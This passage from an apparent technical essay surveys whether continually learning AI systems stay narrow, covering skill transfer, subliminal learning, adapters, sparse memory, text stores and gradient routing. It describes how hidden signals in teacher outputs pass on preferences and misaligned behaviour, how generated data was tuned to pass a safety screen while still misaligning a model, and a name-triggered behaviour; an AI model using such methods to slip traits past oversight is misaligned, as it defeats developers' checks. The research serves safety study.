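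Training on one subject can also make a model worse at another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but may have hindered coding. The training method also seems to matter. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models taught mathematics by reinforcement learning generalised much better to other tasks than models taught to imitate worked answers, which often lost ability outside mathematics. Cursor's coding model learns from use through reinforcement learning, so it is more likely to gain wider skills than a model trained by imitation.

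None of these studies tested whether a model had learned new facts about a subject missing from its training data. A higher score on a science test could mean that the model reasons better about science it already knew. That still counts as widening, because narrowness is defined by performance, but its consequences over many update cycles differ from those of learning new facts. If training mostly brings out ability that pretraining left unused, the gain should level off once that ability is in use, whereas a leaky filter keeps supplying new material. The studies don't show whether the gain levels off, because they cover one or two stages of training rather than hundreds.

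A model with filtered pretraining data has less unused ability to bring out, but better reasoning would still make it more capable whenever a user supplies a document on the excluded subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models already did well on the open-book test, and months of practice at reading technical documentation would probably make a system better at using such documents.

Skills can also come from a second model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model scores each token by the probability the teacher assigns to it. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, gave students only mathematics problems and found that they also improved at code, approaching the level of their teachers. Training on code or science problems also improved mathematics. Within mathematics, problems that the teacher could never solve were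 as useful as those it always solved, so the students seem to have picked up a way of reasoning rather than particular answers. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score even when every problem was mathematical.

The transfer across subjects was strong mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Otherwise, students improved mostly on the subject they trained on. A developer who uses a stronger general model to teach a narrow one therefore can't confine what the narrow model learns to its domain by choosing only in-domain problems, at least if the two models are closely related.

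### Signals that no reader can see

Shared descent matters even more in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love owls through its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. Anthropic reports in its summary of the original study that the student comes to prefer owls, and that the same method can pass on misaligned behaviour.

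This probably happens because every trained network contains accidental connections between unrelated things. A liking for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same accidental connections can only imitate those numbers by moving towards the same liking. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. Making a filter better at understanding text would therefore not help, because the text may contain no meaning for it to find.

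Ordinary prose can transmit a teacher model's preferences too. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a teacher with a preference for a certain animal to paraphrase unrelated sentences, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. When the teacher preferred dolphins, students trained on its paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. For eagles, the increase was 11 points. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and for owls the researchers could not distinguish it from chance.

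Keeping the data to one subject weakens the transfer of a teacher model's bias but doesn't stop it. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a biased teacher answered medical questions, and students trained on its answers showed the bias 34.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for an unbiased model. Students picked up the bias more strongly from random numbers and gibberish. Updates confined to code might have an effect similar to that of the medical answers, though code leaves a writer more arbitrary choices, such as variable names, than some other kinds of text.

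Screening can fail in other ways. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had a model practise writing training data against a safety screen until it produced data that passed the screen and still misaligned a small model. Items that have little effect alone can also have a strong effect together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking teacher, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 harmless lists, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, which had appeared in the prompts for the original 5,000 lists.

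### The dispute over adapters

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it arises from fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of all the model's parameters. They varied the adapter's rank, the number of independent directions of change it allows. The effect was strongest at middling ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

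Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout, although low-rank adapters need a much higher one. Feng and colleagues saw the same peak at middle ranks when they used that rate, but when they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly. With 25,800 training examples, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time.

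Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly once it had 500,000 different examples. Repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times was not an adequate substitute, so the variety of the data mattered more than the number of training steps. This is a risk for a continually learning system, because it receives new examples every day.

Other experiments also show that the effect does not require adapters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it in a fully fine-tuned 160-million-parameter model. Contrary to Anthropic's summary, they also found some transfer between models that began from different random weights, though it was usually much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles both images and text, the effect persisted up to adapter rank 256, and fully fine-tuned students still drew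 cats more often than the original model did. The paraphrase experiment isn't evidence either way, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses.

Nief and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning is only a product of adapters no longer holds, but their finding that it depends heavily on the prompt has not met the same objection. Feng and colleagues reported each set-up at the learning rate that transmitted the preference most strongly, so their figures show how strong the effect can become. A developer who chose the learning rate for other reasons might see a weaker effect.

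Feng and colleagues found that restricting a model's changes made the transfer of hidden preferences stronger, which raises a concern for premise 4. Lowering the adapter's rank and penalizing the size of its changes both had this effect. They suggest that a tightly restricted model can easily fit the teacher's data by adopting a simple preference, while a freer model can fit the data in other ways. A developer who limits parameter changes to keep out off-domain knowledge may therefore be making hidden preferences easier to pass on.

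### How much a hidden signal can carry

Nearly all of these experiments transmit preferences, such as a favourite animal, rather than bodies of knowledge. A preference contains very little information, while a working knowledge of virology includes thousands of separate facts. None of the experiments comes close to transmitting that much.

Recent experiments, however, have gone beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student fine-tuned on 11,000 of these answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The student could already count letters, though badly, so the training improved an existing skill.

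As a skill that the student lacked altogether, Dubiński and colleagues chose predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher learned to do this from 50,000 examples. The student then learned from word lists and answers to ordinary instructions that the teacher wrote, with digits and words related to the task filtered out. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs (an R² of 0.92) and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted directly to the examples.

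That student had access to the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. When the student trained only on the teacher's text, its R² was 0.00, although it learned to answer in the right format. The difference matters for learning in use because conversations and accepted code normally reach the developer as plain text. A developer who distils from a teacher's probabilities gives the student more information than text would, and should worry more about the teacher's other knowledge.

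A coding assistant that trains on its own accepted suggestions almost perfectly meets the condition of shared descent. But those suggestions come from earlier versions of the same system, so hidden signals in them could not supply knowledge that no earlier version had. The signals would matter more if the developer removed a trait and then trained the system on text it wrote before the removal, because that text might bring the trait back. The experiments here did not test this.

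### Which threatens narrowness most

Transfer of skill is the biggest threat to narrowness of the three. It needs no hidden fact or biased teacher, it happens in training that a developer would choose anyway, and it can raise a test score by 20 points. Subliminal learning is the hardest to detect, but so far it is more of a problem for a system's values and habits than for the range of its knowledge.

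Inference is harder to rank. Of the three, only inference could give a carefully filtered model the particular facts its developer removed, and its success depends on how capable the model is. So far, the evidence for it comes from artificial puzzles with thousands of clues each. It may still deserve more attention than a general rise in reasoning ability if the developer mainly fears that the model will learn a single dangerous fact.

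Even a perfect filter would not be enough to keep a system narrow. To measure how much permitted data still improves the system's performance on excluded subjects, developers could train a copy on checked in-domain data for as many update cycles as they plan to run, then give it open-book and closed-book tests on those subjects. A rise in the open-book scores alone would point to better reasoning, while a rise in the closed-book scores would mean the system had learned or recovered facts, or was making better use of those it already had.

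## Freezing parts of the model and limiting what may change

Premise 4 is that limits on parameter changes keep whatever gets past the filter from becoming broad ability. These limits vary a lot in strictness. A penalty lets every parameter change but discourages some changes. An adapter confines learning to a small set of added parameters, while a sparse memory layer confines each training step to a few slots in a large table. Under the strictest limit, no parameters change and the system learns only by saving text.

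Researchers developed most of these methods to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it trains on something new. They want a model that learns all the new material and keeps the old. A narrow system, however, should learn new things only about its own subject. Freezing limits where and how much training can change the model, but it doesn't select what the model learns, so a method could prevent forgetting perfectly without helping to keep a system narrow.

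### Penalties on important parameters

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A network first learns task A and ends up with parameter values θ*. While it learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on parameter i. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in that parameter. The penalty works like a set of springs that hold the parameters near their old values, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter more.

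Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but stopped the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and still remembered the first. In a harder test, one network was trained on ten Atari games in turn. Without elastic weight consolidation, its total score stayed below 1, out of a maximum of 10 for human-level play at every game, but with it the network learned to play several games.

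The penalty makes it hard to keep knowledge narrow because it leaves parameters free to change if the protected tasks do not need them, and off-domain knowledge can use these as easily as in-domain knowledge can. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that very different tasks shared fewer parameters in the network's early layers than similar tasks did. If the same is true of language models, the penalty might hinder a coding assistant less in learning virology than in learning a new programming language.

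A developer could penalize changes to every weight more strongly, but that would also keep the model from learning the programming language. *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out that a method can reduce forgetting simply by learning less, unless training also requires it to learn.

Researchers are still improving these penalties. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) finds that the original method underestimates how important some parameters are. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives the penalty from a choice of what new training should preserve. In principle, a developer could choose to preserve the system's poor performance on off-domain text, and so use the penalty to keep its knowledge narrow. This use is speculative, since Wiest's aim is to retain what a model has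 learned. The penalty is also a local approximation, so it would become less reliable as updates moved the parameters further from their old values.

In a system that is updated repeatedly, the choice of θ*, the values towards which the penalty pulls the weights, affects both how far the model drifts and how much it can learn. If the developer resets θ* to the latest weights after every cycle, the weights can drift a little further each time, with no limit on the total. Keeping θ* at the version that evaluators tested would restrain the total drift, but it would also resist more and more of what the system needs to learn.

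### Adapters on a frozen base

An adapter sets a firmer limit, because training cannot change the original parameters at all. In the most common kind, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, each adapted weight matrix becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The original matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training changes only B (d × r) and A (r × k). The rank r is usually small, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but it can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions.

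For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add the update to W₀ so that the model runs at its normal speed, and subtract it later to recover the original weights. The rank determines how strict the limit is. Hu and colleagues note that, as the rank rises, training with LoRA comes to resemble full fine-tuning.

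The limit also depends on what the developer does between update cycles. If every cycle trains the same adapter, the amount it can hold stays fixed for as long as the system is in service. This is the closest any of these methods comes to permanently limiting new knowledge in the parameters of a system that is still training. But if the developer merges each adapter into the model and starts a new one, the limit applies only to a single cycle. The sum of n updates of rank 8 can have a rank of up to 8n, so after 512 cycles the total change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could be unrestricted. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, that would take about 107 days. Keeping several adapters side by side also loosens the limit. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) finds that a single adapter has a finite capacity that grows with its rank, and discusses using several to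 store more.

### How much an adapter can hold

Suppose a model has 224 weight matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, and the developer adapts all of them at rank 8. Each matrix adds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable parameters, so the whole adapter has 14.7 million.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) estimated how much information fits in a parameter by training small models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the example adapter could hold 52.8 million bits, or about 6.6 megabytes.

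*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to adapters and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small model. That would reduce the figure in the example to between 3.7 and 6.2 megabytes. These are lower bounds, because the amount stored was still rising slowly when training stopped. The amount stored per parameter also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in models that memorised random labels.

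A model that already knows the language can store a lot of text in a few megabytes. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), estimates that memorising a typical training dataset takes about one bit per token. A textbook of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000 tokens, so 3.7 megabytes could hold more than 200 textbooks. Unfamiliar technical writing would take more bits per token, but even at four bits there would be room for over 50. A working knowledge of a subject should need much less space than the full text of its textbooks. Lowering the rank to 1 would still leave room for several textbooks at four bits per token, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that very low ranks can make hidden preferences easier to pass on.

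So an adapter of ordinary size has enough capacity to learn a dangerous subject. A capacity limit could still help if permitted data competes for the same space. The popular assistant in the earlier worked example collects 25 billion tokens a day, which at one bit per token would fill the adapter in about three minutes. Gu and colleagues found that models with limited capacity memorised almost none of the facts that made up too small a share of their training data. If adapters behave the same way, a full adapter might retain little from a small leak of off-domain text. This is probably the best argument for premise 4, but Gu and colleagues studied whole models, and a leak concentrated on one topic could still be learned.

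Thinking Machines found that exceeding an adapter's capacity makes training less efficient but does not set a lower limit on its loss. With a full adapter, the developer would therefore lose some in-domain learning, with no guarantee that the adapter had stopped taking in new material.

An adapter with spare capacity can store rare facts after very few exposures. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data for a rank-4 adapter on a model of 0.5 billion parameters. The rest of the task only required the model to read answers from the prompt. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, the adapter had stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared four times in the data. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

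Training the same adapter by reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never guessed the codes and so earned almost no reward for them. A coding assistant that learns only from rewards might therefore pick up fewer stray facts than one that imitates text. But reinforcement learning did store answers that the model already produced often. If a user uploads a document and the assistant repeats facts from it, rewarding those answers might store the facts.

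The developer can also choose which parts of the model to adapt. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Tan and colleagues found that adapters with about 37,000 trainable parameters stored about 1.5 times as much on feed-forward layers as on attention layers. In a larger model the ratio was more than four, though the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate. Adapting only attention layers would therefore leave less room for arbitrary facts, but Thinking Machines found that it also made adapters worse at the tasks they were meant to learn.

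### What a tiny update can draw out

Limiting trainable capacity restricts only what training adds, and a model built on a frozen general base already has broad knowledge. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of LoRA that can train only a handful of parameters. Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83%.

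Some of that gain may come from how the researchers ran the test, since the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in their second set-up. Even in that set-up, training 13 parameters raised the average across six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. An update of 26 bytes cannot contain much mathematics, so it must have helped the model use what it already knew.

The experiments covered only mathematics, and the researchers trained directly for that improvement. Even so, the results show that a developer cannot judge from an update's size how much it broadens a system's knowledge. If the base model learned virology in pretraining and later training only suppressed it, a small update might bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues saw suppressed biology knowledge return after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

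*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish teaching a model a new ability from drawing out one it already has. The method adds up how badly the model predicts each training example as it learns, then subtracts how badly the finished model would predict the same examples. The difference estimates how many bits of predictive information the model absorbed from the data. A large rise in a test score with few bits absorbed suggests the model already had the ability. *Bits That Count* uses the same quantity and derives capacity limits that predict when adapters will learn less than full fine-tuning. If an update raised a system's off-domain scores, a developer could use this measure to decide whether to look for a leak in the filter or for knowledge the base model already had.

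### Sparse memory layers

Adapters affect how the model processes every input. Sparse memory fine-tuning (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*) is meant to make each change more local. It uses a model in which a large table of memory slots replaces one of the feed-forward layers. Each slot has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value, which is a list of numbers. For every token, the model compares a query with the keys, selects the closest matches and combines their values. In the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter model, the table had a million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers.

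Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, so changing every slot that a batch of training data reads would still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, N is the number of background batches (1,000 batches of general web text), and nᵢ is the number of background batches that read the slot. Search engines use a similar formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

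If a slot accounts for 5% of the current batch's reads but every background batch also reads it, its score is 0.05 × log(1,001/1,001), which is zero, so it is unlikely to change. If another slot accounts for 1% of the reads but only nine background batches read it, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. Training changes the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model for that step.

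Lin and colleagues taught their model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, changing 500 slots per step. To measure forgetting, they tested it on another dataset, Natural Questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well. The advantage over LoRA and full fine-tuning was similar when the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia documents. When the researchers chose slots by how often the model read them for the batch, ignoring the background text, it learned about as much but forgot more.

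Later studies differ on how well sparse memory learns. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model of 0.5 billion parameters. The model learned new facts within a few hundred steps with sparse updates, and improved less in the same time with full fine-tuning. They also tested a second scoring rule, which favours slots that the batch reads unusually often compared with the background. Which rule worked better depended on the task. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 60,000 medical exam questions, and it learned less with sparse memory than with full fine-tuning. The table gives their results for the version that kept the original feed-forward layers, added memory alongside them and used the second rule.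 Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.15 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.72 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.91 |

Sparse memory almost eliminated forgetting but improved the exam score only about half as much as LoRA did. Gupta and colleagues tested one small model on 1,000 questions per measure. They also did not separate the effect of choosing slots from the effect of first training the new memory layers on general conversations.

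If the system is supposed to be a narrow coding assistant, medicine is off-domain, and the 2.5-point gain on the exam is what the limit was supposed to prevent. The trivia score barely changed, which is a success for preventing forgetting but also shows that the system kept its general knowledge. The models trained with LoRA and full fine-tuning lost more of that knowledge, though some of it may only have been suppressed.

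The scoring rule may even make it easier to store material that slips through the filter. It favours slots that the current batch uses a lot and general text uses rarely, whether or not the subject is permitted. If a virology paper got into a stream of code, it would probably use some of these slots, and the rule would let training write to them with little interference.

The limit on each step also only loosely restricts the total change after many steps. Gupta and colleagues' method changed at most 1.4 million memory values per step but could change up to 44 million over the whole run, compared with 9 million trainable parameters for LoRA. Lin and colleagues' table has about a billion values, roughly 70 times the number of parameters in the example adapter, and months of updates could change much of the table.

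Local changes make it easier to keep a system narrow, because a developer could record which slots each batch changed, then inspect or reset those slots if the batch turned out to contain off-domain material. The record would become less useful as later batches changed the same slots.

### A frozen model with a text store

The strictest option is to freeze every parameter and let the system learn by saving notes, documents and records of past work as text. When a new task arrives, a search tool finds relevant entries and puts them into the context window. If the developer deletes all the saved text, the model behaves exactly as it did when evaluators tested it. Developers who use a penalty or an adapter that keeps training can't guarantee this while the updates remain in use. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the security company Irregular, shows that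 any freeze, partial or complete, holds only while no process with write access to the parameters can retrain the model.

The main attraction of text-based learning is that a developer can read what the system has stored, search it for off-domain subjects and delete particular entries. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours this approach partly for that reason, and notes that developers could remove memories if a system drifted too far from the tested version. Such control is much harder when changes are spread across millions of parameters.

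However, a busy system could accumulate far more text than people can read, so a filter would have to do most of the checking, and it would have the same weaknesses as a filter on training data. Some memory systems might store entries in forms that people cannot read, which would remove the main advantage. Another risk, according to the same essay, is that text files are easy to copy. If many copies of an assistant share one store, an off-domain note from one user's session could reach every copy.

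Freezing the parameters also doesn't stop a model from using off-domain text in its context window, as O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed. A user can supply that text directly, whatever the developer does with the store. Keeping the text out of the store ensures only that it is gone in the next session. Letting it into the store is worse, because the system may then retrieve it for someone who never supplied it. Testers should therefore measure off-domain performance both with the store empty and with the store as it is in use.

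The essay on continual learning argues that today's models can absorb and combine only a limited amount of new information from the context window. A frozen model might answer a question from one retrieved paper but struggle to gain the practical command of a field that comes from training on thousands. The text store can keep growing, but only a small part of it fits in the context window at a time. This makes a text store safer than training on the same text, although the difference would shrink if models became better at working from long contexts.

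Freezing a model also prevents some transfer of skills between subjects, because practice at coding cannot change how the model reasons in general. But the developer also loses the improvement in reasoning that practice would bring within the domain. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is a natural way to add facts, but doubt that it suits reasoning and coding, where a system should learn from its mistakes. Notes can preserve some of those lessons, such as a reminder to run a certain test before changing a file. Notes with general advice could also help with work outside the domain, though probably less than training would.

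How much a text store contributes to narrowness depends on the model that uses it. If the developer filtered the pretraining data, the store may be the main way for an excluded subject to persist in the system, so checking it is worth considerable effort. If the frozen model is general-purpose, it already contains much knowledge of the excluded subjects, and even a store with nothing about them will not make the system narrow.

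## Sending unwanted learning to parts that can be removed

Unlike freezing, gradient routing uses each training item's label to determine which parameters that item may change, so a page of virology and a page of code can change different parameters. Off-domain items stay in the training data but change only a removable module, a small set of parameters that the developer switches off before release.

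A developer may train the removable module on items labelled off-domain, instead of dropping them, because the filter will miss other off-domain items. Once the labelled items have taught the module a subject, missed items on that subject also tend to change the module and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged. If this effect is strong enough, the developer can tolerate a much worse filter.

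### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks some of the gradients. If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask made of ones and zeros, training replaces a with

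m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction is the same as before. Only the learning changes, and the developer can choose a different mask for each item.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

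They then trained a language model of 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons, routed the unwanted stories to them during training, deleted the neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the permitted stories to repair the damage. When every unwanted story had a label, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 unwanted stories. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on the permitted stories, and the loss in performance grew with the amount of data routed.

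A test on a model of 0.7 billion parameters separated the knowledge less cleanly. The researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general educational text. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on general text. Some biology knowledge therefore stayed lost after retraining, but the deletion had initially damaged general ability at least as much. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on which data the developer routes and where.

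### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Everything else is permanent. A classifier then sorts the training data into a forget set, a retain set and a large unlabelled remainder, and each group has its own rule:

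| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Whole model runs | Training sets the gradients of the permanent part to zero | Removable part only |
| Retain set | Training sets the removable part to zero | Normal | Permanent part only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model runs | Normal | Both parts |

When the model trains on a biology article from the forget set, it uses all its parameters to predict the text, but only the removable ones are updated. It predicts a history article from the retain set without the removable parameters, which prepares it for their removal. When training ends, the developer permanently sets those parameters to zero.

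The original method blocked gradients at a layer's output, which also distorted the gradients reaching earlier layers and still let unwanted data change some permanent parameters. Selective Gradient Masking calculates every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted ones. The difference was large when Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text. With the original method, the finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through its training.

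### Absorption

The unlabelled group contains whatever the classifier missed, and the rules allow those items to change the permanent part. Cloud and colleagues found that they mostly don't, and call this effect absorption. They suggest that labelled items build features in the removable part that help predict the subject. When the model later processes an unlabelled item on the same subject, these features are active and improve the prediction. That leaves less error to correct, so the permanent part learns less from the item.

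Absorption can extend beyond the labelled material. In a model of 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with that dimension, although nobody had routed them. Absorption seems to require that the removable part is switched on while the model reads unlabelled text. The effect was absent in DEMix, an older design that runs only one module per layer at a time.

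Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past absorption. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and hid some of the Spanish in the unlabelled group. They define leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (Spanish tokens the classifier missed)

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, a model of 64 million parameters read 144 million missed tokens but knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed at 0.02 or below with up to 40% unlabelled, and larger models had less of it, at least between 8 and 64 million parameters.

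A leakage of 0.02 would extend the 61-day estimate from the worked example on filtering to more than eight years. But the 0.02 figure comes from an unusually easy case, because Spanish and English share few words and are simple to tell apart. The researchers also hid Spanish stories at random, whereas a real filter misses the items that look least like its labelled examples, and those are probably the hardest to absorb. The California result suggests that absorption can work on some unfamiliar material, but nobody has measured leakage for the errors of a working filter on deployment data.

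### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In their larger experiment, which used more realistic labels, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect even without deliberate tampering. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter that removed biology articles and another with a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

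The researchers converted each loss into the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to reach it in training. A penalty of 95% means that the ordinary model would need 95% less. They also fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the biology tokens it needed to match a model with nothing removed. The comparison included the unlearning method RMU.

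| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not reported | not reported | not reported | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | about 6% | 92 million |

Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology while keeping more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. It slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. The filtered models have negative penalties on this measure because they trained on more general text in place of the removed biology.

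Both routing and filtering made biology slow to relearn. The whole training set held about 137 million biology tokens, so a model that needs 92 million to catch up is learning the subject almost from scratch. A model treated with RMU needed a seventh as many. However, routing had no clear advantage over filtering on this test. The routed model was slightly worse in general, which could make it slower to learn anything, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early at the same general loss. In that comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss fell faster at the start, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow. The reason to choose routing over filtering is therefore that it tolerates bad labels better.

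*DETER* made relearning much harder with a different technique, which alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered data with steps that raise the loss on the unwanted subject. At 1 billion parameters, its models needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as filtered models did to reach an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The subject and model size differ from the Wikipedia experiment, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that relearning can be made much harder than filtering or routing makes it. A developer who already collects labelled off-domain items could also use them for the loss-raising steps.

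The Wikipedia model trained with Selective Gradient Masking was poor at biology even when its removable part was switched on, with an 85% penalty. This weakness would hardly matter for a narrow system if the company only wants somewhere to discard unwanted learning. A company that also wants to sell a second version with the biology left in would need looser settings, which Shilov and colleagues also tried.

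### Several modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, had the second kind of customer in mind, such as a laboratory that needs virology when the public version should not have it. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), puts several small feed-forward modules beside the main one in every layer, with one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

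h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

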